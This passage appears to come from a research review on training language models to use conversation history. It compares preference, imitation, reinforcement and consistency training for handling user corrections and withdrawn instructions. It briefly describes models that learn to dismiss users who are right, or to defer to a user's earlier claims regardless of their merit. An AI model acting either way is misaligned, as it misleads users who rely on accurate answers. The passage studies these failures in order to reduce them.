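Training on preference pairs made all four models worse at using corrections, though only slightly for Qwen3-4B, and training by imitation made three of them worse. But the same training often helped when the user only added information. With preference pairs, Llama's accuracy on those conversations rose from 47.0% to 55.9%, while its accuracy after corrections fell by more than 20 points. A developer who tested only conversations with added information would have missed that drop.

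The two columns on the right show that the trade-off can be avoided. Reinforcement learning improved both abilities in all four models, probably because it rewards any use of the history that leads to the right answer. The anchor made only a small difference to corrections, and on one model it did slightly worse than the plain reward.

However, most conversations have no answer key. Chen and colleagues also trained with the anchor alone and got similar results, which suggests that the method could work for other subjects. But computing the anchor requires merging the user's messages into one prompt that contains only the correct information, which is easy when a program inserted the errors. In an argument about toads, most of the difficulty is in working out which of the user's statements should still count.

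Consistency training has the same difficulty, since someone must decide in advance which text is irrelevant. If the training pairs treat every disagreement from a user as irrelevant, the model may learn to dismiss users who are right. Dutta and colleagues tried checking changed answers in a fresh context as a safeguard, but it failed in this way because it also threw out every genuine correction.

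Removing all of a model's earlier replies is similarly crude, because some of them are useful. Li and colleagues, who replaced replies with "Acknowledged", suggest training software to choose which replies to keep, using their results from replacing one reply at a time. They haven't built this software, and the value of a reply may depend on the rest of the conversation.

Training on both kinds of example looks more promising. Varshney and Yadav tested three sets of pairs in their third stage. Pairs about withdrawn instructions alone cut relapse from 24.6% to 14.2%, but persistence fell from 85.3% to 82.7%. Pairs about current instructions alone raised persistence to 88.1%, but also raised relapse to 28.4%. Mixing the two cut relapse to 9.4%, with persistence at 83.4%. Peng and colleagues planted both reckless and over-cautious reasoning, and their models improved in both directions.

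For the toad question, a mixed training set could contain the same argument with different endings. In one, the user takes the claim back, and the model should answer as it would in a fresh conversation. In another, the user corrects a real mistake with good evidence, and the model should keep the correction when the question comes up again after a change of subject. A model that ignored the earlier conversation would fail the second example, and one that always deferred to the user's earlier claims would fail the first.
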